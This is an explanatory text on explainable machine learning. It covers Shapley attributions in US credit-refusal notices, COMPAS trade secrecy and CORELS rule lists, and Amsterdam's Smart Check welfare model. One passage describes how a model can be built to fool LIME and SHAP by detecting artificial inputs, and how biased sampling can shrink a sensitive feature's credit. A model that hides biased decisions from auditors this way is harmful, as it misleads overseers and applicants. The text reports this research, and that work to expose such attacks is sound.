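With two features, each of the two orderings counts for half. If the software fills in a missing feature independently of the known one, feature 1 raises the output by 1 in both orderings and gets a credit of 1, while feature 2 never changes the output and gets 0. If the software uses the known feature to fill in the missing one, feature 2 reveals the value of feature 1. Whichever feature comes first then raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of one half.

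Both are valid Shapley computations, but they produce different reasons. Regulation B seems to rule out citing feature 2, because the reasons "must relate only to those factors actually scored in the system" and the model never scores that feature. A notice that cited it would misdescribe the model, even though the calculation was correct.

Filling in feature values independently also has a drawback. To compute the output for feature 2 alone, the software creates applicants whose two features differ, and no such people exist. A flexible model may give these applicants strange scores because its training data contained no one like them. The credits can therefore partly reflect scores that no real person would receive.

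### Different methods, different reasons

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) measured how often explanation methods conflict. It compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several datasets, one of them German loan records. The simplest measure was the share of top features that two methods have in common, which roughly indicates whether two lenders using the same model but different explanation methods would send the same notice. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, their order, and whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Of 25 data scientists the team interviewed, 84% had met such disagreements in their daily work, and they mostly resolved them with rules of thumb.

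Many different explanation tools are still in use. In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 70.6% of the users of post-hoc methods had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques for it. Even a single technique can give different explanations for the same decision. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe a credit applicant for whom software estimates SHAP values twice, with different random seeds, and gets two different sets of important features. The example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it occurs, and the problem can be partly avoided. For models built from decision trees, which are popular in lending, Lundberg and his co-authors published a method in 2020 that computes Shapley values exactly instead of estimating them from random samples.

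Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a simpler one. The methods differ in the neighbourhood of inputs they cover and in how they measure error, and no single method can be best for every neighbourhood. On this view, a lender should decide which applicants the comparison is about and then pick a method to match. That is sound advice for an engineer, but an applicant who receives only a list of reasons cannot tell which comparison the lender chose, or whether it chose one deliberately.

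### A biased model that looks harmless

A dishonest lender could also exploit the way these methods work. LIME and the common versions of SHAP run artificial applicants through a model, and many of these look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues took advantage of this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They trained a detector to distinguish real applicants from artificial ones and placed it in front of two scoring rules:

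- If *x* looks like a real applicant, the model applies a biased rule.
- If *x* looks artificial, the model applies a harmless rule.

In a test on the German loan records, the biased rule decided by gender, while the harmless one used the size of the loan instalments relative to income. The combined model discriminated against real applicants, but LIME mostly received outputs from the harmless rule, so it identified instalments as the main factor. The attack worked less well on SHAP.

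An examiner with access to the model, which applicants lack, could probably catch this trick by changing only the gender on real applications and checking whether the decisions change. These altered applications are so similar to the originals that the detector would have trouble distinguishing them from real ones. The experiment is simpler than a real case because Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking about sex outside mortgage lending. A biased model would more likely rely on a proxy for sex, and an accurate notice would then list that proxy.

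Lenders can give misleading explanations without changing the model. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues showed in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023) that a company can shrink a sensitive feature's Shapley value by choosing which applicants make up the comparison group. Choosing among true explanations is even easier. Martens and colleagues give the example of a woman who is told that she would have got the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man. Regulation B forbids lenders from omitting a principal reason, but enforcing that rule requires someone who can see what the lender left out.

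### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Even an exact attribution, honestly reported, may not tell an applicant whether a small raise would improve their score. Suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant who earns €30,000 a score of 55, against an average of 105. With only one feature, the Shapley value is the difference between the two scores, −50. In one version of the model, the score rises by 2 points for every extra €1,000 near €30,000. In another, it falls by 2 points there and rises only at much higher incomes. If both versions have the same average, income gets −50 in both, even though a small raise would help the applicant in the first version and hurt them in the second.

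Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their main theorem assumes:

- *Completeness*: the credits add up to the gap between the output and the average.
- *Linearity*: if a model is a sum of separate parts, one for each feature, then each feature gets the credit it would get from its own part alone.
- *A rich class of models*: the model could be any of a wide range of flexible functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

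Someone might use the credits to judge whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score. Any rule for doing this has one accuracy rate when the true answer is yes and another when it is no. Under these assumptions, the two worst-case rates add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves. The theorem covers SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients. It does not cover LIME, because LIME's numbers need not add up to the gap.

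The result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP misleads on a typical loan model. It also does not apply to a model known to be simple. In a points score, each credit follows directly from the points per bill or per €1,000, so its direction is never in doubt. For flexible models, Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. A lender can test whether a higher income would have led to approval by entering one and checking the model's decision, as a counterfactual explanation does.

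### The case for narrow questions

Defenders of attribution can accept much of this, because they do not claim that one score suits every purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right way to fill in missing features depends on the purpose. In their credit risk example, they favored filling in missing features independently of the known ones, because an applicant wants to know what the model responds to. A biologist looking for patterns in nature may prefer credit to be spread across related features.

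Lenders also have a fairly narrow question to answer. The official interpretation allows them to select the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below average. If the model is a points score, this is equivalent to ranking the factors by their Shapley values. SHAP extends that calculation to models whose features interact. It can validly identify which factors account for the gap between the applicant and a stated comparison group. The impossibility theorem becomes a problem when someone treats that result as advice on what to change.

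The most relevant practical test supports limited use of explanation tools. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022, updated 2023), the non-profit research centre FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested open-source tools and commercial tools from seven companies on lending models of varying complexity. To check whether a tool had found real drivers of a refusal, they changed the features it named and measured how far the model's prediction moved. Some tools identified such drivers reliably, even for complex models. No tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how people chose and applied the tools.

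This kind of test checks an explanation against the model's behaviour rather than an expert's expectations, so it comes close to the validation the CFPB asked for in 2022. However, different lists of reasons can pass the same test. If a model uses several measures of late payment, for example, two tools may pick different ones. Broad wording on the notice could hide the difference from the applicant, but the more specific the notice has to be, the more the choice of tool matters.

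Research practice does not make the narrow approach easy to follow. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. A manual check of 25 answers agreed with the language model 88% of the time. The figures are therefore approximate, but the gap between them is wide.

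### What refused applicants learn

The CFPB's circular describes the notice as a way to educate consumers, who can use the reasons to improve their position or correct a mistake. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) tested how well different explanations do this. He asked 400 people in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. A quarter got no explanation, and a quarter saw the points system of a simple model. The others were told that the algorithm was a small neural network, and saw either Shapley values or counterfactuals for the loan's size and length. The two models were about equally accurate.

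| Explanation | Felt able to change the application (1 to 7) | Correct answers on how to change it (out of 2) | Correct answers about other cases (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points system | 4.84 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values felt significantly more able to act, but they did no better than people who had received no explanation. They were the best at identifying whether a given fact had worked for or against the application, a question Shapley values are suited to, with 1.52 correct answers out of 2, against 1.36 for people who saw the points system.

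The points system did better partly because it showed people more, including how other answers would have scored. The study also used a single imaginary case, which John-Mathews chose so that both models had the same post-hoc explanation. Still, the case is an example of why applicants need to know whether a factor helped or hurt them. Asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 would have improved the applicant's chances, which few people would guess. A US notice could give only "loan amount" as the reason, since the lender need not explain how a factor counted. Many applicants would then reapply for a smaller loan and reduce their chances.

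### Who checks the reasons in 2026

Applicants cannot test whether a notice matches the model, so the task falls largely to banks and their supervisors. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced federal guidance from 2011 on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The new text mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess a model's design, but ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act on violations of the law. The agencies also rescinded a 1997 document on how to examine credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

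In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for AI. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's position is that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but that AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. The framework sets no enforceable standards.

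The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework does not address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It has called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. The objection is slightly misdirected, because the OCC (2026) intended the framework mainly for generative models and AI agents and left ordinary scoring models to the April guidance. That guidance does not require banks to test whether their stated reasons are accurate either. Applicants already have a right to specific reasons, so independent audits would add more than a guaranteed explanation.

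Colorado, by contrast, will require banks from January 1, 2027 to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). An applicant could then discover that a bill on their record belongs to someone else, but the data alone would not show how much the bill affected the decision.

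When a bank buys a model, the vendor may withhold the code, data or methodology as proprietary. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this but still considers it sound practice for banks to understand and validate the models they buy. The bank can test such a model by submitting applications and comparing the scores. If the vendor also supplies the reasons for refusals, the bank may have to judge their accuracy without seeing how the vendor computed them, even though it remains responsible for the notice.

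## COMPAS: a secret risk score and the short rule list that matched it

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a person will commit another crime. American officials use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Its owner, Equivant (formerly Northpointe), treats the method as a trade secret, so defendants can see their answers and their score, but not how the software calculated the score. By contrast, a refused loan applicant in the United States has a right to know the lender's main reasons.

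An official completes the 137-question COMPAS survey from a person's criminal file and an interview. The questions include whether the person's parents ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. The software returns scores from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

### What Loomis asked for and what the court allowed

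The best-known ruling on this secrecy is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

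Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check his scores because Northpointe would not disclose how it weighs the factors. He also objected that the scores describe groups instead of individuals, and that they take gender into account. Because of the secrecy, the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men.

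The court rejected his claims. It noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which he could check, and that he and the judge had seen the same document. He was also free to argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court did, however, set conditions for future cases:

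- A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- The scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.
- The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.
- The report must carry written warnings. One is that the vendor has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors. Another is that some studies have asked whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

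Under these conditions, judges learn that information is missing but do not receive it. A judge who considers a long criminal record alongside a COMPAS score cannot tell how much of the score already reflects that record. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court itself had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused it over her objection. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, so the state ruling stands.

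### The answer to question 19

The court put some weight on Loomis's chance to check his answers. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, found a wrong answer in his assessment, but finding it helped him little. The lawyer Rebecca Wexler described his case in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). The parole board turned Rodríguez down in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. He discovered that an official had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

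Without the weights, Rodríguez could not calculate whether this answer had changed his score, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When another prisoner's answer to that question was changed from "yes" to "no", his score fell from 8 to 1. This was good evidence that the answer mattered, but only someone who could run the software could say what Rodríguez's score should have been.

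An official agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before his next hearing. Nobody changed it, and in January 2017 he went before the board with the same score. He won parole and left prison that May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017).

Such errors may be common. Rudin points out that if officials get 1% of answers wrong, more than half of all 130-question surveys will contain a mistake. However, not every answer affects every score. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Equivant maintains that the risk score uses only six inputs and that the other questions concern a person's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker write in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that the violence score uses up to 26 of the 137 questions. With 26 inputs and the same error rate, about 23% of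 violence scores would use at least one wrong answer. A defendant has no way of knowing which answers affect the score.

In its defence, Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring process. Rudin and her co-authors quote this and reply that "the agency" does not include the person being scored.

### Source code under a protective order

Wexler proposed using *protective orders*, as civil courts routinely do. Under such an order, a company must show its secret to the other side, and the court can punish anyone who misuses it. A federal judge in Delaware once ordered even Coca-Cola to hand over its formula on these terms.

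Criminal courts have mostly faced this question over DNA-matching software. The most contested program is TrueAllele, which analyses small or mixed samples. In 2015 a California appeals court protected TrueAllele's source code from disclosure in *People v. Chubbs*, and other courts then cited the decision. Billy Ray Johnson, who received a life sentence in California partly on TrueAllele's results, could not get the code even though his lawyer offered to sign a protective order. The developer argued that disclosure would let competitors copy the program.

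In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled the other way in *State v. Pickett*, giving the defence access to TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. The ruling differs from *Loomis* partly because the cases were at different stages. DNA results are evidence of guilt, and a defendant can challenge whether the method is reliable enough for a trial. Loomis made a similar argument about COMPAS, but the Wisconsin court did not consider it because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

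Reviewing the code can turn up problems. New York City's medical examiner developed a DNA program with public money and kept the code secret for years. When a federal judge ordered the city to give the code to one defendant, his experts promptly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors. A company can also disclose its code and stay in business. The developer of STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, lets defendants examine its code under a protective order and claimed 54% of the US market in 2017. The developer told Wexler that the business depends on training and support, not on the code.

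### How CORELS searches for the best rule list

A protective order lets one defendant's experts examine a secret model. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) asked whether the courts needed a secret model at all. Their algorithm, CORELS, produces a *rule list*, a series of if-then statements in which each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits, or a default prediction if none does.

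CORELS looks for the list *d* that minimises

*R*(*d*) = ℓ(*d*) + λ*K*

where ℓ(*d*) is the share of people in the training data for whom the list is wrong, *K* is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty for each rule. For the comparison with COMPAS, the researchers set λ to 0.005. An extra rule therefore has to cut errors by more than half a percentage point to be worth including.

There are far too many possible lists to try them all. The researchers estimated that checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. CORELS uses a method called *branch and bound* to rule out most of them unseen:

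1. Start with an empty list, and keep a record of the lowest value of *R* found so far.
2. Take an unfinished list and add up the errors its rules already make and the penalty for those rules. This sum is its *lower bound*.
3. If the lower bound is no better than the record, discard the list and every longer list that begins with it.
4. Otherwise, add a default prediction, calculate *R* and update the record if necessary. Then extend the list by each unused condition in turn and put the new lists in the queue.
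5. Stop when the queue is empty.

Step 3 is safe because rules added at the end cannot undo the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong for 33% of people, so its *R* is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. Suppose also that an unfinished list of two rules is already wrong for 34%. The lower bound on *R* for any list that starts this way is 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so adding rules cannot make it better than the best list so far.

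CORELS tightens the bound by counting errors that no model could avoid. If ten people have identical features and four of them reoffend, any list must give all ten the same prediction and be wrong about at least four. On the Florida data, this refinement mattered more than any other. The search took about a minute with it but was still far from finished after two hours without it.

CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better. The proof is complete when the queue is empty, because the program has by then examined or excluded every list. It covers only rule lists made from the conditions the program was given, 122 on average in this case, and only the training data. The researchers tested separately whether the list also works on new people.

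### Three rules against 137 questions

The data came from the news organisation ProPublica, which had obtained the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The task was to predict who would be charged with a new crime within two years. Angelino and her co-authors split 6,907 records into ten parts, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, ten times over. This list was typical of seven of the ten rounds:

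1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

On average, the lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of new people. COMPAS predicted correctly for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. This difference is much smaller than the variation between test groups, so the two were effectively tied. When limited to age and prior offences, CORELS found an even shorter list with comparable accuracy.

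Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, reached a similar result with a different kind of model, a weighted sum of two features. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) lists these as age and the number of previous convictions. Dressel and Farid also found that COMPAS was no more accurate than online survey respondents with little or no expertise in criminal justice. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* largely replicated this finding, with 64% accuracy for the volunteers, and also fitted its own simple model.

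| Study | COMPAS | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Angelino and colleagues | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Dressel and Farid | 65% | 67% |
| *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* | 65% | 68% |

All three comparisons use the Broward County records, so they are not independent. None of the models is very accurate. About 48% of the people in the data reoffended, so always predicting no new charge would have been right about 52% of the time.

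ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants, and the rule lists had a similar imbalance. With the list, though, a likely cause is easy to find. It uses little besides age and past crimes, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Because the rules are known, people can openly debate whether a court should count those facts in this way.

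ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this was a mistake, because COMPAS seems to treat age in a more complicated way than ProPublica's model could capture. Northpointe's guide for practitioners had printed an equation in which the violence score changes linearly with age. When Rudin and her co-authors found that the Florida data did not fit it, the company replied that the equation was only an informal description.

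### The Rashomon set

Rudin does not think the Florida result was luck. She argues that accurate simple models probably exist for many problems, and her argument turns on what is called the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. In symbols, if *F* is a class of models, *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f*, and *f*\* is the model with the lowest error, the set is

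{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }

where ε is a small margin, such as one percentage point.

Any dataset is finite, so it can rarely identify a single correct model. Many models may have almost the same overall error but make different predictions for individuals. Rudin reasons that if this set of models is large and varied, some of them will probably be close to a simpler function, which will then have nearly the same error.

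She offers this as a hypothesis. Variety in the models' predictions makes a simple member of the set likely. Size alone does not guarantee one, since a thousand neural networks with slightly different weights could all be accurate and all be unreadable. One practical sign of variety is that very different methods perform equally well on the same data, as happened in Florida. Angelino and her co-authors found no significant difference in accuracy between CORELS and a range of other methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. This supports Rudin's hypothesis better than the tie with COMPAS does, because she believes COMPAS is a fairly simple secret formula.

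Researchers have also begun to explore the set of good models directly. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* generated 350 nearly optimal models from six yes-or-no features of the Florida data to study how much each feature mattered, especially race. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extended CORELS to find every good rule list instead of only the best.

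### Why a seller might prefer a complicated model

If accurate simple models are so common, companies might be expected to sell them. Rudin's explanation is that they are hard to charge for. Anyone who has seen the Florida list can apply it for free. Keeping it secret would not protect it for long either, because a competitor who could submit invented defendants would need fewer than 1,200 of them to cover both sexes, every age from 18 to 70 and up to ten prior offences. A vendor therefore has a reason to make a secret model more complicated than it needs to be. (Explanations can give a model away too, a problem that returns with the reasoning text of language models.)

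COMPAS does not illustrate this argument about incentives. If Rudin is right that the formula is simple, Northpointe protected it through trade secrecy and the courts rather than complexity. By 2020 the company was trying to patent the model, and a patent would make it public.

Rudin proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. She concedes that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.

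### Where the argument is weaker

Rudin makes her strongest claims about structured data, in which each feature already means something, such as age or prior offences. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, and she accepts that the choice of algorithm matters much more for such data. Her group has built image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from the training data, and they are roughly as accurate as the original networks. But they are still neural networks and much harder to follow than three rules. Even for structured data, one county's records are not enough to show how often simple models match complex ones. The discussion of Amsterdam's welfare model covers evidence from other tables of data.

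Finding the best simple model can also be very hard. The Florida problem had only 13 yes-or-no features. Reducing the penalty λ from 0.04 to 0.0025, which allows longer lists, raised the running time on a dataset of New York police stops from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, computing time and analysts' time cost less than a flawed model. But she acknowledges that many organisations have nobody trained to build an interpretable model.

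Another difficulty is that someone has to choose among the many good models. In three of the ten Florida rounds, CORELS typically returned a list with one more rule, which predicts a new charge for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old man with two prior offences would be low risk under the shorter list and high risk under the longer one. Each list was provably the best for its training data, and any two rounds shared most of their training data.

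Rudin sees this freedom as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without losing accuracy. For the 24-year-old, it means that a court could not justify its choice by accuracy and would have to defend it on other grounds. Neither group of researchers recommends using its Florida lists in practice. CORELS counts a false alarm and a missed reoffender as equally bad, so a court that adopted one of the lists would also be accepting that judgement.

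## Amsterdam's welfare check: a white-box model in a live pilot

The rule lists that matched COMPAS were used only in research, but in 2023 Amsterdam tried a white-box model, Smart Check, on real welfare applicants. It selected applications for the city's investigators to examine. The city disclosed the model's code, whereas the German credit bureau SCHUFA keeps how its point score works a trade secret.

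Amsterdam had good reason to be open. Dutch officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the child care benefits system, after the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and refers suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection, flag fewer people and find errors in a larger share of flagged applications. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to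 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

### A sum of curves

Smart Check is an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). This is an additive model, so its output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each feature or pair of features. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first EBM software at Microsoft. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

*g*(*p*) = β₀ + Σ*ⱼ* *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ*ᵢⱼ* *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

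Here *p* is the predicted probability and β₀ is a baseline. Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one feature, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a grid of values for a pair of features. For yes-or-no predictions, *g*(*p*) is usually the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The bank's points score is a simple case in which every curve is a straight line and no features are paired.

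The following applicant and all the contributions are invented, but the features resemble some that Smart Check used.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −0.40 |
| Earlier welfare benefits | Yes | +0.30 |
| Addresses on file | 4 | +0.45 |
| Assets | €2,000 | −0.15 |
| Addresses and assets together | 4 and €2,000 | +0.10 |
| Total | | 0.30 |

The probability is 1/(1 + *e*^−0.30), or about 0.57. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so it would have flagged this one. Without the pair term, the total would be 0.20 and the score 0.55, just under the threshold.

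A reader finds the applicant's value on the horizontal axis of each curve and reads its contribution off the vertical axis. The same curves apply to every other applicant. If the address curve were at +0.10 for two addresses and the pair term stayed the same, this applicant's total with two addresses would fall to −0.05, and the model would not flag them. The model adds these contributions to get its score, so explaining the score requires no post-hoc method.

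The software learns the curves as follows:

1. Set the baseline and start with every curve flat at zero.
2. Take the first feature and fit a small decision tree to the errors that remain, using only that feature.
3. Add a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve.
4. Recalculate the errors and move to the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first and repeat.
5. Look for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining errors, and learn a grid for each selected pair.

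For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend steps of 1% and 5,000 rounds. With such small steps, the order of overlapping features hardly matters. Suppose two features are exact copies and together explain an effect of 1. With full steps, the whole effect is assigned to whichever feature comes first. With steps of 1%, the first is assigned 0.01, the second 1% of the remaining 0.99, and so on, until their shares reach about 0.503 and 0.497.

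Ordinary boosted trees also correct their errors step by step, but a single tree can combine many features. This often makes the model more accurate, but it prevents anyone from plotting each feature's contribution as a single curve.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Rich Caruana, one of the EBM's developers, had worked years earlier on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, he recalls that a neural network was more accurate than a rule-based model trained on the same data. But the rules were easy to read, and one was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

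The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that the asthmatics died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home the people who most needed care. Caruana (2017) notes in a set of slides that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern. Even if the team had removed it, they would not have known what other bad patterns the network contained.

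*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) argues for additive models that experts can understand, validate and edit. In such a model, asthma has its own term, so doctors can see that it lowers the predicted risk and remove it without changing any other curve. However, removing the term only makes asthma neutral, when untreated asthmatics are at higher risk. The right value can't be learned from the data, because no hospital could ethically withhold treatment to measure it. Doctors have to rely on their own knowledge instead.

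The readable model also showed similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that a health insurer could use the same model without repairing it. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients who receive the usual care, and the asthma term is correct for that purpose, so whether a term is wrong can depend on how the model is used.

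### What the readable form costs in accuracy

The strongest evidence that EBMs lose some accuracy comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared 16 models on 51 datasets. It used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected win rate of 91%.

| Model | Type | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | Additive model | 1202 | 1292 |
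| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1206 | 1532 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1229 | 1446 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1432 | 1489 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1246 | 1569 |

The last column shows the results after the researchers tried up to 201 settings for each model and combined the best versions. With default settings, the EBM matched LightGBM. After tuning, RealMLP was far enough ahead of the EBM that it would be expected to beat it about five times in six.

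Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much. On another measure, the best model for each dataset had an error 14.4% lower, on average, than the tuned EBM's. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.90, cutting its error by that much would raise the AUC to about 0.914.

Additive models did better in other comparisons. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 methods on 216 datasets. The EBM ranked first at predicting quantities and had a slight lead at sorting cases into two classes, but every model in the study was interpretable, so the result doesn't show how the EBM compares with boosted trees.

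These findings are compatible if additive models perform well on many tabular datasets but fall behind other models on some. They should fall furthest behind when the outcome depends on interactions among three or more features, because an EBM has no terms for those interactions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this limitation for additive models in general.

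Meanwhile the competition has improved. *Tabular foundation models* are neural networks trained in advance to handle new tables. Prior Labs, which develops one, reports in its *TabPFN-2.5 Model Report* that its model outperforms tuned boosted trees. The newest of these models had a win rate of about 83% on a benchmark of 189 classification tasks, according to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*.

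The shape of a readable curve also depends on how the software learned it. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that equally accurate additive models can contradict each other, as the Florida rule lists did. They also found that models limited to a few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) shows visibly different curves from models that forecast bicycle rentals about equally well. An EBM's curve describes one model exactly, but someone still has to decide whether the relationship it shows holds in the real world.

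### The first model and its repair

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 features included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The developers also tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies several problems with the training data. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only around 7% of welfare recipients in practice. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model could reproduce that bias.

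Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

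By another measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants instead. It was wrong about 39.60% of the Dutch applicants it flagged, compared with 33.33% of the non-Dutch applicants. The city considered this measure too focused on efficiency, but choosing between the measures was a question of values that reading the model's curves could not settle.

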